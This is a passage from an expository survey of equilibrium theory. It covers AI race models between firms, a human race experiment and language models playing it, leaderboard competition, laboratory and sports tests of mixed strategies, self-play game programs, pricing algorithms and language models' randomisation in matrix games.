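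One way around the problem is to find something true of every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh did this for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy is a best reply after every possible history. Any firm can pause, and its rival then has its own reasons to be careful, since a disaster would end the rival's profits too. This guarantees each firm a minimum value in every such equilibrium. If disaster by a given date were too likely, the firms' total expected profits would be too small to give both of them that minimum, so the probability of disaster by any given date has an upper limit.

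The result requires r > α and g > ½, so the numerical case falls just outside it. The ceiling also provides little information unless the risk is high. Where mutual racing is an equilibrium, the ceiling is at least the probability of disaster under mutual racing, and no other path from the threshold is more dangerous than mutual racing.

When risk is low (λ is below the lower boundary) and firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome for firms that start together at the threshold. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discounting condition is r + λ > 5.

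### Hidden capabilities

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, but AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, the first firm keeps this lead until a disaster occurs.

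The value of cheating grows with the lag, and pacing is an equilibrium as long as cheating is worth no more than pacing. In the numerical case, if λ is 0.8, the lag can be at most about 0.35 units of time, or a little over a quarter of the average time to disaster once firms are above the threshold. If λ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. If λ is 1 or more, pacing can be an equilibrium for any lag.

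Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. However, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not ensure it. Their paper also assumes that undeployed models create no risk, which is optimistic because a company's internal use of a model could cause harm.

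### Basins of attraction in a simpler race

If a race has two equilibria and players learn from experience, the outcome may depend on how they start. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a game simple enough to show exactly how. Two players represent competing companies, and each chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

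In each round, each player earns 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end also wins a prize of 100, which the players share if they are tied. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk, p, times the fraction of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

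Suppose for now that there are only two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Two safe players tie, so each earns 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. A safe player who meets an unsafe one loses the race and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The unsafe player earns 121.6 if there is no setback, so 121.6(1 − p) on average. Two unsafe players earn an average of 68(1 − p) each.

| Average payoff | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
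|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, p = 0.6 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, p = 0.9 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

For any p between about 0.515 and 0.921, both players choosing Always Safe is a strict equilibrium, and so is both choosing Always Unsafe. Each therefore attracts nearby populations under the replicator dynamic. To find the boundary between their basins of attraction, suppose that a fraction s of a large population plays Always Safe, the rest play Always Unsafe, and players meet at random. A safe player earns 5.4 + 53.6s on average. If p is 0.6, an unsafe player earns 27.2 + 21.4s, and the two payoffs are equal when s is about 68%. The population moves to universal safety if s starts above that level and to universal unsafe development if it starts below. If p is 0.9, an unsafe player earns 6.8 + 5.4s, and the boundary falls to about 3%.

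The equilibria are the same at both levels of risk, but the share of starting points from which the population moves to safety grows from about a third to almost all. If p is 0.6 and 60% of players start out safe, the population gradually abandons safety, even though everyone ends up earning 27.2 instead of 59.

### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

Theories of equilibrium selection try to identify one equilibrium from the payoffs alone. The most obvious candidate is the one everyone prefers, which is mutual safety at both levels of risk. But players may be afraid to choose Safe, since it earns only 5.4 if the other player doesn't.

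John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion called risk dominance that takes this danger into account. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, Always Safe earns 32.2. Always Unsafe earns 37.9 if p is 0.6 and 9.5 if p is 0.9, so mutual unsafe play is risk-dominant at the lower risk and mutual safety at the higher one. The risk-dominant equilibrium changes at a maximum risk of about 0.66. In games of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction under the replicator dynamic.

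That doesn't explain why a population would end up there. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) offered an explanation in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. In their model, people tend to switch to whichever action is doing better, but each person occasionally makes a random change. Very rarely, enough random changes happen at once to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. As random changes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, which is called stochastically stable. In symmetric two-by-two games with two symmetric strict equilibria, this is the risk-dominant one. A strict equilibrium may therefore not be stochastically stable, as Yildiz points out in *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides.

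Suppose 100 players are in the race game with p at 0.6. If all of them are unsafe, about 68 have to switch to Safe at the same time before Safe becomes the better choice. If all of them are safe, only about 33 have to switch to Unsafe before Unsafe becomes the better choice. If each player switches at random with a small probability ε, these events have probabilities of roughly ε^68 and ε^33, so the population moves from safe to unsafe far more easily than it moves back. If p is 0.9, only about three players have to switch to move an unsafe population towards safety, while about 98 have to switch to move a safe one back.

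However, this applies only in the very long run, which may never arrive. If each player makes a random change in 1% of rounds and corrects it in the next, it would take about 10^40 rounds for 33 of 100 safe players to change simultaneously. At a maximum risk of 0.6, a population that started safe would remain safe for any practical length of time, although the theory selects unsafe play. Small groups would switch to unsafe play much sooner, since three or four simultaneous changes are enough in a group of ten.

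The prediction also depends on random changes being equally likely in both equilibria. They might be rarer in the safe equilibrium, where people have more to lose and so might be more careful. Suppose a change that has probability ε in an unsafe population has probability ε³ in a safe one. Then, at p = 0.6, the probability of leaving the safe equilibrium is roughly ε^99, compared with ε^68 for leaving the unsafe one, so the theory selects safety instead.

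### What people did

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people could choose Safe or Unsafe in each round, so they had many more than two strategies. Adding just two of these changes the equilibria. Both copy the opponent's previous choice, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always Safe is then never an equilibrium strategy. A player who starts with Unsafe and then copies an Always Safe opponent stays half a step ahead throughout and wins with very little risk. That player earns about 99 on average in a nine-round race with p at 0.9, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

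With all four strategies available, players choose Unsafe in every round of every pure equilibrium if p is 0.1 or 0.6. If p is 0.9, the only pure equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so they stay safe throughout. If a player opens with Unsafe against this strategy, the two take turns being unsafe, and the risk of a setback is too high to make this worthwhile. The basins calculated for two strategies therefore depend heavily on leaving out the other two, although both players are still predicted to stay safe when p is 0.9.

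The participants did not behave like this. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 0.1, and 56% when it was 0.6 or 0.9. The data supported neither of the two kinds of prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People did not choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Unsafe choices were significantly more common only at 0.1, a condition the researchers added later.

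An evolutionary model with the four strategies could fit the broad pattern, but it fit best when players responded only weakly to payoffs. A player who compared themselves with someone earning 30 more would then copy that person's strategy with a probability of 57%, compared with 50% if payoffs had no effect. Payoffs determine the equilibria, so a model in which payoffs matter so little gives little support to the equilibrium prediction.

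Each person played only one race of about nine rounds against one opponent, so the results show only that the equilibria did not predict how inexperienced players behave. They can't show where play would have gone after hundreds of races, which is what theories of basins of attraction and stochastic stability are about.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. But in the preregistered model, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others overall, the estimate was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than people responding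 to each other.

The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was only just significant, and not significant if the analysis left out what players did in the first round. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

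### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe least often, at 17%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83%. Claude Sonnet 5 played it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 played it 33% of the time. The rate for people was 56%.

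These averages hide very different strategies. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 0.1 and almost never at 0.9, which roughly matches how the equilibrium changes. GPT-5-nano was cautious in nearly every race. Pham and colleagues sorted the action sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while most models kept to a few. One sentence in the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk could also affect play more than the payoffs did. Depending on the model, Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most daring description than with the most cautious one.

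It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Its overall score was 59%.

Pham and colleagues also ran a version of the game that replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the game was identical. The model failed the comprehension check for this version, updating the race state correctly 12.5% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore treat its choices as responses to a prompt rather than as informed attempts to do well in the game. Equilibrium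 predictions assume that players respond to the payoffs, so these results can't be evidence for or against such a prediction unless the players can work out the payoffs. Larger models may well work them out more reliably.

### When rankings are too sharp

Some races have no pure equilibrium. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes a game in which developers invest in their models to win head-to-head comparisons on a public leaderboard. In the simplest version, two developers compete on one capability, and each unit of investment costs c and adds one unit of capability. A developer who is ahead by z wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−τz)), where τ measures how sharply the leaderboard separates similar models. Each developer's payoff is its probability of winning minus its costs.

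A small improvement raises the probability of winning the most when the developers are level, and then it does so at a rate of τ/4 per unit. If τ is less than 4c, investment never pays, and the only equilibrium is for neither to invest. If τ is greater than 4c, there is no pure equilibrium at all. Take c = 0.25 and τ = 4:

1. If the developers are level, each wants to move ahead, because a little more investment adds to the probability of winning at four times the rate at which it adds to costs.
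2. A developer who is behind never wants to stay slightly behind. It does best either to overtake or to invest nothing.
3. If one invests nothing, the other does best to invest 0.66, which wins 93% of comparisons. But the developer who invested nothing could then invest 1.32 and win 93% itself, raising its payoff from 0.07 to 0.60.

If the two developers keep making best replies in turn, investment rises by 0.66 at a time to about 3.3. Overtaking then costs more than it is worth, so one developer gives up, the other cuts back to 0.66, and investment starts rising again.

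Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium in this game, because payoffs are continuous and no developer would invest more than 4, the value of a guaranteed win. The equilibrium is easiest to see in the extreme case of a perfectly sharp ranking, where the better model always wins and the game becomes an all-pay auction. Each developer is then equally likely to invest any amount from 0 to 4, and on average spends exactly as much as it expects to win. This is a definite prediction of average spending, but not of which developer will lead or for how long.

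Raman and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough relative to the sharpness of the ranking. For example, if an investment of x produces a capability of a·log(1 + x), a pure equilibrium exists whenever τ is at most 1/a. They also found that the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. They don't claim that competition on leaderboards caused this.

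### Why race models reach opposite conclusions

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the equilibria of AI races, mostly because they assume different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because safety work slows the growth of capability and the payoffs include no loss from a disaster, both countries reduce safety work to the minimum. The paper justifies leaving out that loss on the grounds that the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future.

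*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) includes the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence in a game where two states choose to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. They found that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, with mutual restraint as one equilibrium, once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

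But Tan argues that in a race already under way, even an enormous shared loss would not deter anyone. Suppose that the first to deploy wins a prize worth 10, and that whoever deploys, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and makes each side lose 100. Deploying first is worth 8 − 20 = −12, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. The expected loss from catastrophe lowers both figures by 20, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the figures would be −32 and −40, and both sides would still rush to deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did.

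In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a higher risk favours pacing, because the leader controls how far the frontier is above the safety threshold and can reduce the risk by pausing. Tan's players expect their rival to deploy anyway, so waiting does not prevent the catastrophe. Neither assumption is right for all races. The number of developers close to the frontier probably matters a great deal, because a leader's pause reduces the risk less if several others are about to overtake it.

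The models also differ on the effect of transparency. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential paper, models several teams that compete to build the first AI and can save time by skimping on safety. In the model's equilibrium, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as the teams know more about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms find restraint easier to sustain when they can see each other's progress. The teams in the earlier model choose their safety precautions only once, so they can use what they know to judge how much risk to take but can't respond if a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, which deters cheating.

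### Ruling outcomes out

Equilibrium analysis is more reliable for excluding outcomes than for choosing between them. With the numbers used earlier, Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing cannot occur in a Markov perfect equilibrium if λ is below 0.5. Either firm can secure at least the value of mutual racing by racing, whatever its rival does, and when the risk is this low, that value exceeds the value of pacing. This conclusion requires no theory of how firms form expectations or which equilibrium they select. If it applies, a voluntary agreement to pace will fail unless something changes the profits or the risks.

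If safety research advanced at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a λ of 0.8. A smaller increase, to 0.55, would leave both equilibria in place, and its effect would depend on what the firms expected of each other. If the risk instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at some risk levels racing remains an equilibrium however close the speed of safety research comes to the maximum speed of development.

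Such predictions still need testing, because behaviour may not change when a boundary in the model moves. It did not change in the race experiment when the maximum risk rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

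## How people and algorithms play compared with equilibrium

In the race experiment, people behaved much the same when the equilibrium changed. Conversely, people often play differently when experimenters change a payoff without changing the equilibrium. In *Stochastic game theory*, Goeree and Holt (1999) argued that game theory explains human behaviour much better without the assumptions of perfect rationality and perfect foresight.

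### Changing payoffs without moving the equilibrium

In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount between $1.80 and $3.00. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. As long as the penalty is more than one cent, each player wants to claim one cent less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $1.80. This equilibrium is strict, and it is the only outcome consistent with common knowledge of rationality.

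In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had 50 people play the game with a penalty of $1.80 and with a penalty of 5 cents. Close to 80% claimed the equilibrium amount when the penalty was $1.80, and about as many claimed the maximum when it was 5 cents.

High claims are sensible when the penalty is small. Someone who claims $3.00 instead of $1.80 loses 5 cents if the other player claims $1.80, and gains $1.15 if the other player claims $3.00. So $3.00 is the better claim if there is more than about a 4% chance that the other player makes it too. With the large penalty, $1.80 is better in both cases. If both players claim $3.00 under the small penalty, they are also at an approximate equilibrium, because neither could gain more than 4 cents by changing their claim. A game's only exact equilibrium can therefore be a poor prediction if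 players could gain only slightly by deviating from a very different outcome.

In another of Goeree and Holt's games, two people each choose an effort level. Each earns the lower of the two levels, minus the cost of their own effort. Any effort level is an equilibrium if both people choose it, as long as a unit of effort costs less than it can earn. Raising the cost within that range doesn't change the equilibria, but people put in less effort.

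The 2001 paper also includes a version of matching pennies, with payoffs in cents:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row: bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff in the top-left cell from 80 to 320. In equilibrium, Row still chooses top half the time, because Row's probabilities only have to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs have not changed. Column should choose left one time in eight instead of one in two. Among 25 pairs of players, 16% of Column players chose left, close to the equilibrium prediction, but the share of Row players who chose top rose from 48% to 96%, far above the predicted half.

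However, the Row players did well. Column players chose left 16% of the time, so top earned 85 cents on average and bottom earned 74. Row players would have been indifferent only if Column players had chosen left exactly 12.5% of the time. Any higher share made top the better choice for every Row player, so a small departure from equilibrium by Column players justified a large one by Row players.

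### Quantal response equilibrium

The best-known repair keeps the idea of equilibrium but allows for errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), players make smoothed responses instead of exact best replies, and their beliefs match how often the others really choose each action. In the most common version, the logit, the probability of an action is

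e^(λ × its average payoff) ÷ the sum of e^(λ × average payoff) over all the player's actions.

In a quantal response equilibrium, the parameter λ measures how precisely players respond to payoffs. If λ is zero, they choose at random, and as λ grows, their choices approach a Nash equilibrium. Because choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every finite game has a quantal response equilibrium for every λ. Like Nash's theorem, this result doesn't show how players reach the equilibrium.

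For the game with the payoff of 320, measuring payoffs in units of 40 cents, the formula gives:

| | Row chooses top | Column chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| λ = 0.3 | 70% | 47% |
| λ = 1.2 | 85% | 30% |
| λ = 5 | 68% | 14% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| People | 96% | 16% |

In a Nash equilibrium, Column moves away from left until Row has no reason to prefer top. When players make errors, Column doesn't move quite that far, so top still pays more and Row chooses it more often. The model therefore correctly predicts the direction of Row's response. It can't predict a share of top choices above about 85% for any value of λ, but with only 25 Row players, the gap between 85% and the observed 96% could be chance.

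This better fit depends on λ, which is not in the payoff table, so researchers have to estimate it from behaviour. Its value depends on who is playing and on the units of payoff. Researchers can test the model more strictly by estimating λ in one game and using it in another. Goeree and Holt did this with effort games, where an estimate from pairs of players helped to predict the choices of groups of three. If researchers let the errors take any form, the model can reproduce any set of choice frequencies in a single game, as Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008.

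### Games with the same equilibrium but different stability

Quantal response equilibrium is still a fixed point, so it can't describe play that keeps changing. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) tested whether stability could predict such changes. It used variants of rock, paper, scissors that share the same equilibrium, in which players choose rock a quarter of the time, paper a quarter and scissors half, and earn 48 points on average.

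In the stable variant, a win earns 30 or 60 points more than a tie, and a loss earns 6 or 12 fewer. The unstable variant swaps these amounts, so a win earns 6 or 12 points more than a tie and a loss earns 30 or 60 fewer. Under the best-response dynamic, play converges to the equilibrium in the stable game. In the unstable game, it approaches a triangular cycle related to the one Shapley found.

The researchers ran 11 sessions with eight students each. Every student played 25 three-minute periods and earned points according to the group's average mixture. A coloured map on the screen showed what each possible mixture would currently earn. In some periods the students could change their strategy at any moment, and in others only once every nine seconds.

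When students could adjust continuously, the group's mixture of actions circled the equilibrium in both games, with significantly larger loops in the unstable one. A second unstable variant reverses which action beats which, and there the group circled in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts.

Learning theory also gives its own prediction of average play in the unstable game, because the cycle spends more time in some places than in others. The figures below come from periods in which students could switch instantly:

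| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Average over the cycle, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Students, stable game | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 47.6 |
| Students, unstable game | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |

Students in the unstable game played almost exactly the cycle's average, though they earned less than it predicts. The Nash equilibrium was a fair approximation in both games, but Cason and colleagues had enough data to reject it statistically in every treatment, and they could reject the cycle's average in two out of five.

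One prediction of stability theory clearly failed. In the stable game, the loops usually shrank from period to period, but they levelled off about 0.1 from the equilibrium instead of disappearing. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps that were too large. Large steps can keep play circling an equilibrium that it would converge to if people adjusted gradually.

It is also unclear how common such cycles are outside this laboratory, where the coloured map made best replies unusually easy to see. An earlier experiment by the same economists, reported in *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), used ordinary software and a game with four actions, and its data were too noisy to reveal cycles. In the later experiment, cycles also seemed weak or absent when students could change actions only every nine seconds. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors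 Population Game"* (2013) reports that the method for counting cycles contained two mathematical mistakes, and that correcting them reveals significant cycles in those periods as well.

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every game in this experiment, and the equilibrium is the same in each. Play strayed farther from it in some games than in others, and turned in different directions, because the games' payoffs differed in ways that affect the equilibrium's stability but not its location.

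### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Students have had little practice at being unpredictable, so economists have also studied professional athletes. A tennis serve resembles matching pennies. The server aims left or right, the receiver leans left or right, and the server is more likely to win if the receiver leans the wrong way. One player wins the point and the other loses it, so the game is zero-sum and researchers don't have to guess what the players want. In equilibrium, the receiver leans each way just often enough to make the server indifferent between aiming left and right, so serves to each side should win equally often. Researchers can check this without knowing the payoff table.

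In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders checked about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship tennis matches and could not reject equal win rates for serves to the left and right. Gauriot, Page and Wooders repeated the test in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023) with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Win rates in men's matches fitted the equilibrium closely. They fitted less well in women's matches, mainly when the receiver ranked in the lower half. But the women came far closer to equilibrium than students did in a classic laboratory experiment, where the same test rejects equal win rates with only 5,250 decisions.

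Equilibrium also requires that nobody can predict a serve from the ones before it. Both men and women failed this part of the test, although higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men.

Two later studies reject equal win rates even for the best players. In one of them, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) also counted serves aimed at the receiver's body and allowed a serve's chance of success to depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves. Most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, won more often with some serves than with others. The researchers estimate that the best sequence of serves would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%.

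This gain is less realistic than it looks, since it assumes that Djokovic would not adapt. The scoring system also magnifies small advantages. If a server's share of points won rises from 50% to 55%, the share of service games won rises from 50% to 62%. But Anderson and colleagues also found significant gains from mixed strategies that would be harder for a receiver to detect. They think the players optimise well enough but have mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

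*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) separates ordinary tennis points from those on which the server risks losing the game. For ten of the best servers of 2010–2015, it rejects the hypothesis that they played equilibrium on each point, with 99% confidence. Most of these servers used their most successful serves more often under pressure. When the researchers pooled all the points, as earlier studies had done, most of the evidence against equilibrium disappeared. They add that Walker and Wooders's study supported equilibrium only weakly when it failed to reject it. In 29 of its 40 comparisons, the win rates differed by at least five percentage points, but the samples were so small that only two of the differences were significant.

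Saving a good serve for important points may be rational, because opponents return it better the more often they see it. The players could then be at an equilibrium of the whole match even though win rates differ on individual points. If so, the test rejected the assumption that each point is a separate game, and not equilibrium play itself. Similarly, if muscle memory means that repeating a serve changes its chance of success, successive serves could be predictable even in equilibrium.

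Penalty kicks in football seem to fit equilibrium better, but the samples are small. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues and found the broad patterns that equilibrium implies, such as kickers aiming at the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 kicks and could reject equal scoring rates between sides for only two of 22 regular kickers. One such rejection would be likely by chance. But for a player who takes 30 kicks, half to each side, and scores 80% of them, a standard test would detect a difference between the sides only if it were nearly 30 percentage points or more.

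Athletes may not carry this skill over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers also played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory games. Levitt and two colleagues could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data were inconsistent with equilibrium. If athletes do approach equilibrium on the field, it is probably because of long practice with one game rather than a general ability to reason about games.

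### Programs that learn by playing themselves

Computer programs have come closest to turning an existence theorem into a practical method. In 2017 the program Libratus beat champions at two-player poker, partly by making very large bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), top players did not then make. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, was harder. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the program DeepNash ranked third among players on an online Stratego site in 2022.

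*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that beat the most successful Stratego player in history with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The player had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also beat three leading players at a faster version of the game. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

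Ataraxos learned by playing against itself and raising the probability of decisions that led to wins. Ordinary learning of this kind tends to cycle in games with hidden information. To damp the cycles, Sokota and colleagues limited how far each update could move the strategy and added regularisation, which keeps the strategy from becoming extreme. Both the updates and the regularisation were stronger early in training than later.

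Simpler training can also produce strong play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play an online war game in seven days on four graphics processors, with rewards only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The program consistently played better with a running average of its network's parameters than with the latest ones. This resembles the advantage of time-average play over current play, although averaging a network's parameters isn't the same as averaging its strategies.

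Because these games are two-player and zero-sum, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value on average, whatever the opponent does, and strategies from different equilibria are interchangeable. The programmers therefore don't need a model of how people play, and any equilibrium the training finds will do. This isn't true of driving on the narrow road, where a program that learned by practising against itself might settle on the left and then crash into someone who keeps right.

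These victories support equilibrium as a goal but count against it as a description of expert play. In a zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, two equilibrium players would each average 50%, counting draws as half a win. Ataraxos scored 85% on that measure, so its opponent can't have been close to equilibrium, although he had won four world championships. The result also doesn't prove that Ataraxos plays an equilibrium, because one exploitable strategy can beat another, as always showing rock beats always showing scissors.

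Programs have also succeeded outside two-player zero-sum games, where the guarantee can't explain their success. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program beat professionals at six-player poker, in which the other players can make an equilibrium strategy lose. The techniques behind Ataraxos also produced record results in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. In these games, such results are evidence of a program's skill against particular opponents or with particular partners.

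### Pricing algorithms

When two firms set prices, both can gain at their customers' expense, so the game is not zero-sum. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that independent algorithms might learn to charge more than the competitive price dates from around 2015 and became a major topic after a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They studied Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates the long-run value of each price from its own experience. Their algorithms repeatedly settled on prices above the equilibrium of the one-shot game.

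*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose where both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. The paper also notes that most research on pricing algorithms concerns two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms.

High prices can have two different causes. Suppose two firms have no costs and each sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. In the one-shot equilibrium, both charge 0.67 and earn 0.44. If both charged 1, each would earn 0.5, but either could then earn 0.56 by cutting its price to 0.75.

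The threat of a price war can sustain the higher price. If both firms return to 0.67 forever after either cuts its price, the firm that cheats gains 0.06 once and loses nearly that much in every later round. Charging 1 is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each firm values the next round's profit at more than about 53% of the current round's. In this case, the algorithms' prices are consistent with equilibrium theory, and the analyst has compared them with the equilibrium of the wrong game. The repeated game has many equilibria, including one in which both firms always charge 0.67.

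Prices can also rise by mistake. Suppose that, while testing prices, two firms happen to raise and lower them together, and each estimates demand from its own price alone. When both prices rise by 0.1, each firm's sales fall by 0.05, half as much as if it had raised its price alone. Each firm therefore underestimates how much its own price affects its sales, calculates that its best price is 1, and never learns that it would earn more by charging 0.75 while the other charges 1. The firms arrive at these prices without threats or punishment, even though neither price is a best reply to the other.

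*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that simple pricing systems can systematically produce prices above the competitive level without any threats. These systems estimate demand with a faulty model, then choose the price that looks most profitable. Earlier work had identified correlated price experiments as one cause of such high prices, but the paper finds that the firms' algorithms need not be exactly synchronised to produce them.

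Whether an algorithm makes this mistake depends partly on what it learns from. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reviews research which found that prices may become competitive or stay high depending on whether algorithms learn what their unused prices would have earned. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) contrasts low-regret algorithms, which provably reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game, with other natural algorithms that tend to price above it. In general, though, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. An analyst who knows only that the pricing game has an equilibrium can't predict which of these outcomes will occur, because that depends on how the algorithms learn.

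### Language models in matrix games

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six language models the same kind of matching pennies game that Goeree and Holt had used, with the payoffs in dollars. Anyone can download three of the models, and the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial. The models made each decision in a new conversation. When they reasoned before answering and Row's special prize was at its highest, they chose top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. This is close to the 96% Goeree and Holt found among people, and far from the equilibrium's 50%.

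When the prizes were symmetric, the models chose each action about half the time, but they were not mixing. As Row, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did so at least 348 times out of 360. Their choices split evenly only because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts.

In the sample of replies Foster read, all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all of Haiku's as Column, worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. This isn't clearly irrational in a one-off game, since a player who expects the other to play the equilibrium is indifferent. But every copy of a model tends to make the same choice, so an opponent who has seen a few copies play can predict the next one's choice.

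The models also failed to randomise correctly when told which probabilities to use. Asked to choose one letter with a probability of, say, one third, Haiku and Gemini always picked the likelier letter. A tool that supplies random numbers largely solved this problem, reducing every model's average error to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points. But the tool helps only when a model uses it, and in the game itself some models often did not. An opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models, while its gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

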